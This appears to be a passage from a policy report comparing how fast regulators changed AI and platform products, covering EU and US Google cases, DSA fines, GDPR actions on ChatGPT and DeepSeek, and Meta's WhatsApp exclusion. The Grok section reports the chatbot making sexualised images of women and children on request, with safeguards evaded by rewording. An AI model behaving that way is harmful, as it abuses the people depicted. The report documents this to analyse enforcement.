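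The Commission says the decisions followed a thorough investigation and extensive dialogue with Google. Some of Google's critics suspected that politics played a part. PYMNTS's *European Publishers and Startups Call for Swift EU Decision in Google Case* (2026) summarises a March 2026 letter in which European publishers, technology companies and start-up groups asked the Commission to finish the case. They warned that its credibility was at stake and that it should not appear to yield to pressure to weaken the DMA. The groups had a commercial interest in a quick decision, and neither explanation accounts for the exact length of the case.

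Google didn't change its search measures during the first year of the case. Its March 2025 compliance report confirmed that it had made no further changes since March 2024. It later proposed and tested new designs, and the July 2026 decision gave it 60 days to comply.

Google rolled out redesigned search results in early September, about two weeks before the deadline. The redesign covers searches for hotels, flights, transport and products, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA*. Tushar Mehta (2026) reported in *Google Search is being forced to change* that results from specialist services such as Expedia and Booking.com can now appear ahead of Google's own.

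Google says that this makes search worse and has warned that it would have to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants, according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026). Google may be right about some searches, but every figure behind the warning comes from Google, as Stanciuc points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (2026). The Commission called the proposed changes substantial progress and said it would monitor how Google carried them out, so the September launch did not end the case.

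The decision also left open how the same principles would apply to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Google has proposed an approach for both, but the Commission said only that talks would continue. Google launched both features after the investigation opened, so a case about ranking links can reach a decision before anyone has settled how it applies to newer products.

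Specification proceedings, another DMA procedure, are quicker. In these, the Commission spells out how a company must meet an obligation, without first deciding whether it has broken the law and without imposing a fine. It opened two against Google on 27 January 2026 and issued binding measures on 16 July, less than six months later.

According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google must let people start rival AI assistants by voice on Android phones and use them to do things in other apps, such as book a taxi. It must also share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search.

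The product changes are due much later. Google must begin sharing data in January 2027, and Android users should start to benefit in July 2027, nearly 18 months after the proceedings opened. Google has challenged both orders in the General Court, arguing that they would weaken privacy and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. An appeal doesn't suspend an EU decision unless the court agrees, so the deadlines stand for now.

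The older competition rules still apply, and the Commission is also using them on AI. Both of the antitrust investigations into big technology companies that it had open in January 2026 concerned AI, and one was about Meta's terms for rival chatbots on WhatsApp.

### The US search case

In American competition cases, a judge makes the formal decision. The US Department of Justice and eleven states sued Google on 20 October 2020, arguing that it had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying Apple, phone makers and others to make Google the default search engine.

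The trial began in September 2023, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had broken the law. He held a separate hearing on remedies in the spring of 2025, issued his decision on 2 September 2025 and settled the remaining terms that December. The ruling on liability came almost four years after the lawsuit began, and the remedies decision came 13 months later. The total of just under five years is close to the EU average, but it excludes the Justice Department's investigation before it sued.

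Generative AI barely featured in the original lawsuit, which was filed two years before ChatGPT came out, but it was central by the remedies stage. The judge wrote that its emergence had changed the course of the case, and he extended the remedy to Google's Gemini chatbot app so that Google couldn't use the same kind of contract to dominate AI assistants.

Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, Search, Chrome or Google Assistant. It can still pay companies to install these products or make them the default, but default agreements can last no more than one year. Google must also give qualifying competitors, which can include AI companies, some of the data behind its search engine and sell them search results for a limited period.

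Competition from AI was also part of the reason the judge refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for default placement. AI companies were already attracting users and investment on a scale that earlier search rivals never had. If the case had ended before ChatGPT appeared, Google couldn't have made that argument, and the remedy wouldn't have covered Gemini.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to pause the data-sharing requirements in the meantime. The Justice Department filed its own appeal in February.

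## How long do platform safety cases take, and what did the Grok case show?

The European Commission has taken between 19 and 28 months to fine a platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA). That is quick compared with its competition cases, but a company can change its software in days. Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also runs inside X. X and xAI restricted Grok's image editing within about three weeks of the first reports that people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has decided whether X broke the law, almost eleven months after Ofcom opened the first British investigation.

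### The Digital Services Act so far

Most of the dates in this table come from the European Commission's list of its DSA actions, updated on 6 November 2026. The times run from the formal opening of each case.

| Case | Opened | Outcome or current stage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, rewards for watching | April 2024 | Commitments, August 2024 | 3½ months |
| AliExpress, first part | March 2024 | Commitments, June 2025 | 15 months |
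| TikTok, advert database | February 2024 | Commitments, December 2025 | 21½ months |
| Temu, illegal products | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
| X, transparency | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 23½ months |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta, several issues | April 2024 | Open, latest preliminary findings December 2026 | Over 31 months |
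| TikTok, design of its feed | February 2024 | Open, latest preliminary findings November 2026 | Over 33 months |
| X, recommender systems | December 2023 | Open | Over 35 months |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | Open | Over 10 months |

The three fines took a median of 23½ months. The Commission had asked the companies for information before it opened these cases, but counting from those requests adds only two to four months. Three fines are too few for a firm base rate, and the median will probably rise, because the older open cases have already lasted longer than any finished case.

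TikTok Lite was by far the quickest case to close. The app rewarded users with points for watching videos. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to impose interim measures, and TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. In August TikTok committed to withdraw the feature from the EU permanently (Cullen International, 2024). The rewards were new, so TikTok gave up little by dropping them.

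The other settlements took longer. TikTok's commitments on its advert database took nearly as long as X's fine and came after the Commission's preliminary findings. AliExpress settled only part of its case. The Commission accepted its commitments in June 2025, sent it preliminary findings on the remaining issues the same day, and fined it 13 months later. In these few cases, settling saved a lot of time only when the company gave up the disputed feature at once.

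The AliExpress case also shows that an open investigation doesn't always make a company comply. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, the infringements ran at least until June 2025, 15 months into the formal case.

A product may still take months to change after a fine. The company must submit an action plan, the European Board for Digital Services (a body of national regulators) gives an opinion, and the Commission then decides whether to accept the plan. The Commission approved Temu's plan five months after fining the company. AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit its plan. The Board and the Commission then have a month each to respond.

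X has taken longer. The decision against it covered its paid blue checkmark, which the Commission said deceives users, its database of adverts, and researchers' access to its data. It was the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026). *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says that the Board judged the plan insufficient as a whole, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

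X now has six months to carry out the plan, followed by an outside audit. If it keeps to that schedule, the changes will arrive around January 2027, 37 months after the case opened, and researchers will notice them more than ordinary users will. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's challenge, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

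### Britain's shorter record

Ofcom has had less time to enforce the Online Safety Act. Platforms' duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and their duties to protect children that July. By January 2026, Ofcom had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms and issued six fines. One fine was against a "nudification" site, which uses AI to undress people in photographs, for lacking robust age checks. Some of the other investigations may still lead to fines.

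Ofcom has concentrated on age checks for pornography, beginning with its sector-wide *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025), which opened in January 2025. Almost 20 months later, in September 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced a £700,000 fine for a provider that had no age checks, plus £30,000 for failing to answer an information request. That provider's site introduced checks at about the time of the fine. Other sites had added them earlier without being fined.

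X also negotiated commitments on hate and terror content with Ofcom, which accepted them in May 2026. X has since sent in its first quarterly report (Ofcom, 2026). These commitments are separate from the Grok case.

### Grok, day by day

In 2025 xAI added an image generator to Grok, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Misuse grew sharply in late December, when Grok began granting large numbers of requests to alter photographs that other people had posted (Fortune, 2026). Users asked the Grok account on X to remove a woman's clothes or put her in a bikini, and the account published the result.

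Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, separately estimated X's output and also counted about 23,000 sexualised images of children.

On 2 January 2026, India's IT ministry gave X a 72-hour ultimatum, according to a Rest of World report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Grok Is Being Used to Depict Horrific Violence Against Real Women*. The ultimatum expired on 5 January, the day Ofcom contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. Grok was still accepting such requests on 6 January.

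X answered Ofcom by the deadline. On 9 January it also limited Grok's image editing to paying users. This counts as a first product change because free users lost a function, but it did little to protect the people in the photographs. According to Futurism's log of events, paying users could still undress people in photographs, and the separate web version of Grok kept producing graphic sexual images for free.

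Indonesia then blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia followed on Sunday (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI that month demanding stronger safeguards. It called the block a preventive measure while legal processes continued, and said it would last until xAI had effective safeguards. The Philippines also blocked Grok.

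Ofcom opened its formal investigation on Monday 12 January. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, warned in Parliament the same day that X could face a fine and possibly a court order blocking the site. Musk had called the British government "fascist" over the weekend.

Late on 14 January, xAI announced much broader restrictions. According to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*, the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whichever country the user was in. X also said it would stop people from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal, but did not name those places.

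Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) helps check the announcement against Grok's behaviour. Its reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images privately on request until that Wednesday. On Thursday this appeared to have stopped, at least in some countries.

Indonesia later lifted its block, though the safeguards remained easy to evade. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) found that the safeguards blocked obvious requests but that users could get round them with creative wording. The end of a block is weak evidence that a product is fixed, because a government may accept a promise or decide that most of the harm has stopped.

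### The formal cases, eleven months on

Ofcom sent legally binding information requests to X in the week after it opened the case. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it couldn't investigate xAI over illegal images made with the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography isn't covered.

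A chatbot that can produce pornography must have age checks to keep children from seeing the images, but that duty doesn't protect the person in the photograph. The same picture could therefore lead to a case if a user made it on X and posted it there, but not if a user made it on Grok's own website and kept it. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks.

Ofcom then ran a behavioural audit of X and Grok in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices its researchers controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules.

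On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to concentrate on illegal content, setting aside the parts about protecting children without making any finding on them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that it had found a fault in X's age checks, which under certain conditions let unverified accounts see pornography, and that X had fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom has not issued provisional findings, and it promised another update before the end of the year.

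Ofcom said in February that such investigations typically take months. It has gone eleven months without issuing provisional findings, which isn't necessarily neglect, since X could challenge a careless decision. But the case began as a matter of "the highest priority", and it has taken far longer than the product change people were waiting for in January.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. It will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report beforehand (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

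*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok. In one of them, X rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely tied to it, so X should have covered it in the reports. The Commission presumably already knows whether it received the special report. Deciding how far X's duties extend to Grok and whether its safeguards were adequate will probably be harder and take longer.

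The Grok case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, which is normal for the DSA so far. The Commission took 7 months to send preliminary findings to X in the earlier case, 9 for Temu, 10 for Pornhub, 15 for AliExpress and 18 for Meta. If the Grok case takes as long as the three that have ended in fines, a decision will come between August 2027 and May 2028. Vergnolle says the US government is pressing the EU to scale back enforcement, which could lengthen the wait or weaken the result.

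Privacy regulators have broader reach over xAI than Ofcom has. On 3 February, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation into X and xAI, covering how they developed and deployed Grok. The office will examine whether they used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which in 2024 had dealt with X's use of posts to train Grok, also opened an inquiry into the images. Its inquiry into TikTok's data transfers took about three and a half years. At that pace, it would reach a decision on Grok in 2029.

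### Which pressure worked?

Ofcom was one of several sources of pressure on X. The 14 January restrictions also came 12 days after India's ultimatum and four days after the first block, and X received bad publicity throughout the period.

Publicity without legal pressure seems to have achieved little at first. Musk initially laughed off the trend, according to Reuters, and nothing changed for users until the day of Ofcom's deadline. X made only a weak change that day, which suggests it still hoped to keep the feature.

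The wording of the final restrictions is a better clue. X blocked the generation of certain images only where they are illegal, so legal risk must have shaped at least that part of the policy. But the limit on the Grok account applied everywhere, including in countries where no regulator had acted. X may have applied it worldwide to protect its reputation, or because one setting was more convenient for a public account.

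Kendall credited British law for X's changes to Grok, saying the Online Safety Act had provided "the tools to hold X to account" (City AM, *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*). She was defending her own government's law, and Ofcom was not close to using the Act's strongest tools. Ofcom said in February that the law sets a high bar for asking a court to block a site, and that it was unlikely to do so routinely.

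Indonesia and Malaysia could block Grok without waiting for a court. Their blocks were the only measures before 14 January that made xAI lose users, and Malaysia had made effective safeguards the condition for restoring access. Only xAI knows how much it feared losing those countries, or whether it expected others to follow. The blocks probably mattered partly as a warning that larger markets might do the same.

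Pressure through payments and app stores is the hardest to assess. Ofcom did not ask a court to cut X off from payment companies and advertisers in January. Apple, Google or a payment company could have warned X privately, and outsiders might not know. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the EU legally require app stores, payment providers and web hosts to check for this kind of abuse. That requirement would make it easier to see what they did in the next case.

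Two later episodes distinguish the effects of regulation and publicity more clearly than the January events do. The age-check fault that X fixed for Ofcom was not part of the public scandal, so the investigation probably prompted the fix. In June, xAI removed sexualised images after a magazine article, without a new order from any regulator. But both were small repairs, and we can't infer from them what it takes to make a company give up a popular feature.

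Legal pressure probably determined when X made its concessions in January. X made the first on a regulator's deadline and the larger one within days of the blocks and the British investigation. Publicity was probably a large part of why the regulators moved so fast.

### What remained in June

The January restrictions did not end the problem. Social Media Today notes that Reuters could still get Grok to make sexualised deepfakes in early February. It also reports that WIRED later reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine content on Grok's website and found that dozens led to sexualised images and videos, some of which showed people who had not consented.

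IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that the images included prominent women and that xAI removed the links WIRED found. The links show that xAI was still hosting such images five months after its announcement. They are weaker evidence of how often Grok was making new ones, because WIRED did not take a random sample and some of the images may have been older.

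WIRED found these images on the standalone website, where Ofcom had said it couldn't investigate image-making. The Commission's case concerns Grok's functions inside X, so it may not cover the website either. X's most visible restrictions applied to the public Grok account, where the scandal had begun. A forecaster who recorded only the January announcement would count the case as fixed within three weeks, although the company had fixed only the most public part.

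A decision against X would also leave many other sources of such images unaffected. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50, including 46 women, were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. They say most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites, while the DSA's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. Britain and the US now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, but EU law sets no fixed deadline, even though its ban on nudification tools took effect in December 2026.

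## How quickly have data protection authorities changed generative AI products?

Data protection authorities have changed generative AI products within weeks, mostly by using urgent powers or persuading a company to hold back. Their formal decisions are few and take far longer. The European authorities that looked into ChatGPT's launch have published only one fine, which a Rome court annulled in March 2026.

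### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI patched it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports of the bug (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024).

On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It cited the bug, but according to PPC Land (2026) it also had broader concerns about OpenAI's legal basis for using the data, what the company told people, and the lack of age checks. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so the order was in effect a ban on the product, and OpenAI cut off access in Italy.

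On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and gave OpenAI a list of conditions. QuiFinanza's *ChatGpt, le condizioni del Garante della Privacy* (2023) lists five. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and added an age check, according to Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, the date of the last 2023 entry in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

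The Garante's April order also required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, and the Garante later found that the company had not carried it out.

The formal case moved much more slowly. The Garante sent OpenAI two requests for information in 2023, the second in October, which OpenAI answered in November. The Garante notified OpenAI of the alleged breaches on 26 January 2024, received its written defence in March and heard the company in person in April. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month awareness campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. It published the decision on 20 December.

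OpenAI appealed in court, which automatically suspended the campaign. In March 2025 the judge suspended the fine too, provided OpenAI gave a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision and cancelled the guarantee.

OpenAI cut off Italian users less than two weeks after the bug and restored access with an altered product 39 days after it. The formal decision came 593 days after the bug, about fifteen times as long as the altered product took. The annulment came two days short of three years after the bug.

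The legal case may still be open. In June 2026, PPC Land noted that the Garante could appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court. No later public report appears to establish whether it did.

Nineteen months is short compared with the median of about four and a half years in the earlier table of GDPR cases. The Garante saved time by acting alone, which meant it did not have to circulate a draft or answer foreign objections, but the court disallowed this.

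### Why the court annulled the fine

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) examined only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that Italy was no longer the right country to decide the case.

When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI had no base in the EU, so each national authority could act for people on its own territory. OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023. Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante sent OpenAI its formal accusations. This recognition made the commission the lead authority under the one-stop-shop rule.

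The GDPR has no rule for cases in which the company acquires an EU base partway through. The EDPB said in a 2019 opinion that a pending case should move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. The opinion isn't binding legislation, but the judge treated it as an authoritative guide, and in February 2024 the Garante was still nine months from a decision.

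The Garante argued that the opinion covers only continuing breaches, and had therefore sent those to Ireland and kept the ones it considered finished. The judge rejected the distinction, partly because the Board had written that the problem "mainly" concerns continuing breaches, which implies that it can concern others. She also thought the distinction would be difficult to apply, because deciding whether a breach has finished means examining the substance of the case, and a court ought to know which authority is competent before it does that.

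She added that other authorities investigating OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland after February 2024. Only Italy had gone on to a decision.

The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. It also didn't review the emergency order of March 2023, which OpenAI's lawsuit didn't challenge. The judge listed urgent provisional measures among the exceptions that let a national authority act even when another country's authority leads the case. So the ruling removes a fine that didn't change the product, but authorities can still use the kind of emergency power that led to changes in 2023.

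*Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) disputes the reasoning. It argues that an authority leads because the company has its base in that authority's country, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before the base existed, which would leave nobody able to act on it. The argument is strongest for the bug itself. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a data breach, so OpenAI's time ran out on 23 March 2023, a day before it incorporated the Irish company.

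*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, takes the more relaxed view that the file "merely changes hands" and that Ireland will presumably deal with it. The EDPB's aims support that view, since it chose the date of the final decision as the cut-off partly to avoid cases that no authority regards as its own. But that aim doesn't itself give Ireland the legal power to act on the old conduct, so the question stays open until Ireland does so or the EU's Court of Justice rules. The Rome judgment comes from a single judge at first instance, so it doesn't settle the point for other countries.

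Christakis and Monga also worry that other companies will copy the sequence. A foreign company could launch across Europe with no base there, wait to see which authorities open cases, then set up a subsidiary in the country it prefers and have every undecided case sent there. The court made no finding that OpenAI had planned this, and the timing is ambiguous because OpenAI incorporated the Irish company four days after the bug but six days before the Italian ban.

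### The other ChatGPT investigations

Spain, Poland, France and several German states also looked into ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. The Polish case followed a complaint by Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, about biographical details that ChatGPT had invented. The French authority received at least five complaints. The EDPB set up a task force that April to coordinate this work.

The task force reported in May 2024, but gave only "preliminary views" and noted that the investigations were continuing. By then Ireland had become the lead authority, and the task force acknowledged in a footnote that pending cases about continuing breaches should go there. Christakis recalls a call shortly after the Italian fine in which an official from another authority said its own OpenAI decision was ready and should appear very soon. By March 2026, neither that decision nor any other had appeared.

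The cases had been open for almost three years by then. The national authorities stopped because the cases were transferred to Ireland, but the transfers don't show what Ireland has done with the files. At the pace of its TikTok inquiry, a decision would come in the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

Canadian regulators concluded in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land. The finding also came more than three years after ChatGPT launched, but it addressed the legal question that the Rome court didn't reach.

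### Training on Facebook, Instagram and X posts

Ireland's data protection authority has handled generative AI mostly through agreements. In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe, after what Christakis calls intensive engagement with the authority.

Meta's pause lasted about eleven months. During that time, the Irish authority asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI models, and the Board answered in December 2024 with the first Europe-wide guidance on the subject. Meta began training in May 2025 with fuller notices and a better way for people to object. It also took steps to strip identifying details from the data and filter the model's output.

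Christakis says the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal. The safeguards changed a lot, but Meta still trains on Europeans' public posts unless they object, as it first planned. By the categories used earlier, this was a delayed launch with new notices. No authority fined Meta over the plan or ruled on whether the first version was lawful.

The Irish authority was more forceful with X. In August 2024 it urgently applied to the Irish High Court to stop the company from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. No lead authority had used such powers over AI before. The proceedings ended in September, less than two months after they began, after X agreed to stop the practice permanently.

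This change was quick and affected training, whereas OpenAI's changes in Italy mostly added information and choices around the product. The change is also harder to verify, because users can see whether a chatbot asks for their age but not which posts were used to train a model or what Grok had already learned from them.

### DeepSeek, Replika and Character.AI

DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, attracted millions of downloads within days, and the Garante responded almost as fast. It limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies that run the service (Garante Privacy, *Relazione sull'attività 2025*, 2026). *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) dates the announcement to 30 January 2025.

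The Garante's ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, nearly fourteen months after it was imposed. Christakis describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market because it failed to engage with the GDPR's requirements. The Garante had issued a similar order against OpenAI, which negotiated and was back in four weeks. How quickly an authority first acts is therefore of little help in forecasting what follows, which depends on how much the company wants access to the market and whether it will talk to the authority.

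About a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek in parallel in June 2026. DeepSeek has no EU base. Christakis and Monga point out that if it opened one before the authorities reached final decisions, all their cases would go to a single country under the Rome court's reasoning.

The Garante had earlier targeted Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. Acting on press reports and its own checks, it urgently ordered Luka on 2 February 2023 to limit its processing of Italian users' data. Enforcement Tracker's *Luka Inc* dates the €5 million fine to 10 April 2025, 26 months later. The Garante announced the fine that May, when Luka had already appealed and the case was pending.

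The EDPB notes that the Garante also ordered Luka to bring its data handling into line with the GDPR. The authority therefore still thought there was something to fix after Luka had spent more than two years under an urgent order and an investigation. As that investigation ended, the Garante opened a separate one into the hardest question in the case, how Luka had trained the model behind Replika.

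The Garante fined the company behind Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, €158,000 in July 2026, about 1% of the OpenAI fine. The news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that the regulator found faults in the privacy notice, the protection of minors and the age checks. The company had also been late in assessing the risks to people's data and in appointing an EU representative, so it did both eventually, though perhaps not because of the investigation.

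### What the two readings support

| Case | First dated step by an authority | First product change | Formal decision | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | Urgent order, February 2023 | No dated change | €5 million fine, April 2025 | Appeal pending in May 2025 |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Urgent order, March 2023 | Access cut off within days; back with changes on 28 April 2023 | €15 million fine, November 2024 | Annulled, March 2026 |
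| ChatGPT, other EU countries | Investigations, spring 2023 | None separate from Italy's | None by March 2026 | Several files sent to Ireland |
| Meta, AI training | Talks ending in a pause, June 2024 | Paused June 2024; began with new safeguards in May 2025 | None | Settled by agreement |
| X, Grok training | Court application, August 2024 | Use of posts suspended by September 2024 | None | Settled by agreement |
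| DeepSeek, Italy | Urgent order, January 2025 | Effectively shut out of Italy | None reported | Ban in force in March 2026 |
| Character.AI, Italy | Investigation, start date not public | No dated change | €158,000 fine, July 2026 | Fine announced |

Christakis concludes from most of this history that enforcement has largely failed, because the only fine for the period when ChatGPT launched no longer stands. He also concludes that the authorities changed how AI companies operate in Europe through bans, negotiations and a court application. These conclusions are compatible because the failure he describes is in formal decisions, not in changing products.

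The Garante has fined the makers of Replika and Character.AI, so the first conclusion doesn't mean that Europe has never fined a generative AI company. The conclusion also rests on less evidence than a list of five or more national investigations suggests. All of them concerned OpenAI, and Ireland's recognition of its subsidiary took cases away from several authorities at once. For forecasting, the investigations are closer to one failed case than to five.

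Most large AI companies already have an EU base or can create one, so Italy's 19 months is probably too optimistic for them. It is a better guide for companies with no EU base, such as DeepSeek, though authorities may struggle to enforce their decisions against them.

The failure also leaves the law unclear. Authorities have published a lot of guidance on training models with personal data, but no final European decision now establishes whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training ChatGPT. Christakis points out that only formal enforcement sets a precedent for other companies. A private settlement with X or Meta binds only that company.

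The Italian ChatGPT case is good evidence for his second conclusion. The Garante set its conditions on 11 April 2023, and ChatGPT returned 17 days later with a notice, an opt-out and an age check. OpenAI might have added some of these anyway, but it is very unlikely that it would have added all of them in Italy that month.

Christakis goes further and says that none of the changes would have happened voluntarily, including OpenAI's decision to set up in Europe. The dates count against the claim about Europe, because OpenAI incorporated its Irish company before the Italian ban and before most other authorities had opened a case. Regulatory pressure may have sped up the formal recognition in 2024, but it can't have started the process unless OpenAI foresaw it.

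The second conclusion also covers fewer authorities than it seems to, because only Italy and Ireland produced the dated changes in the table. No product change has been linked specifically to the ordinary investigations in Spain, France, Poland and Germany, although they may have made OpenAI readier to satisfy Italy. Urgent orders, court applications and negotiations over planned launches have led companies to act within weeks or delayed them for months, but simply opening an investigation has not visibly done either.

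The fast changes were also mostly small. OpenAI added privacy notices, an opt-out setting and an age check, and kept its model. Meta delayed training its model, then went ahead. X promised to stop using certain data. No authority has made any of these companies withdraw or retrain a model.

The two conclusions may also become harder to reconcile over time. Companies negotiate partly because they fear what happens if they refuse. A large fine that survived appeal looked realistic when OpenAI accepted Italy's conditions in 2023 and when Meta and X gave way in 2024. Companies with an Irish base now have a court judgment showing how a national authority's fine can be overturned without anyone examining their conduct. A company that relies on it may still fear losing a market overnight, as happened to DeepSeek in Italy, but it has less reason to worry about the case that follows.

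## Can an interim order change a product before the case is decided?

An interim order can change a product years before a regulator decides whether the company broke the law. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp for free, and ChatGPT returned there in July. The Commission is still investigating whether Meta broke the law. The order came about eight months after Meta announced it would exclude rivals, compared with four to five years for an average competition case. But by then most of Europe had been without the rival assistants for almost five months.

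### What the Commission has to show

Under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, which sets the procedure for EU competition cases, the Commission can issue an interim order only if two conditions are met. It needs evidence that the company is breaking competition law "at first sight", which is less than the full proof that a final decision requires. The case must also be urgent, meaning that waiting would risk serious and irreparable damage to competition.

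The second condition is hard to satisfy in a young market, because nobody can say exactly when competition ends. The Commission dealt with this problem in its 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom. According to *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, that decision made clear that the power to issue interim orders also covers harm that builds up gradually.

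An order must also be proportionate, which means weighing the company's interests against everyone else's. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

### Why the Commission rarely used the power

The EU's courts recognised the Commission's power to issue interim orders in 1980, in Camera Care. In 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicines, to license the structure of its data to competitors. The court suspended the order within a few months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and didn't think the harm was irreparable, and the Commission eventually withdrew it. *A rare show of force*, by the law firm Houthoff, says this experience probably contributed to the power going unused for nearly two decades.

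Regulation 1/2003 then wrote the power to issue interim orders into legislation, and the Commission used it only once before 2026. During its investigation of Broadcom, it ordered the company to stop applying exclusivity clauses in its contracts with six major customers. Broadcom settled the following year and gave up the clauses for seven years, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). The company had changed its contracts before the case ended.

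The legal standard for interim measures has discouraged officials from using them. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes a Commission-funded review in which several interviewees, including a Commission case manager, called the harm test excessively burdensome. It also cites the researcher Carla Farinhas, who argues that competition law's turn towards detailed economic analysis of effects pushed the Commission away from acting early.

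The procedure is also slow. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the Commission largely follows the same steps for an interim order as for a full case. National authorities generally face a lower threshold and fewer steps, and France's authority uses interim orders more than most.

### How Meta shut out rival assistants

Businesses connect their own systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. A travel agent, for example, can use it to message customers. AI companies used it to offer chatbots inside WhatsApp, and OpenAI reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT that way.

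On 15 October 2025 Meta published new terms that barred companies from the interface if AI was their main offering, but a shop could still use AI to answer its customers. The ban applied to new AI providers immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026, which left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp. The American company behind the assistant Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival complained, according to Foo (2026), in *Meta ordered by EU to allow rival AI chatbots back on WhatsApp*.

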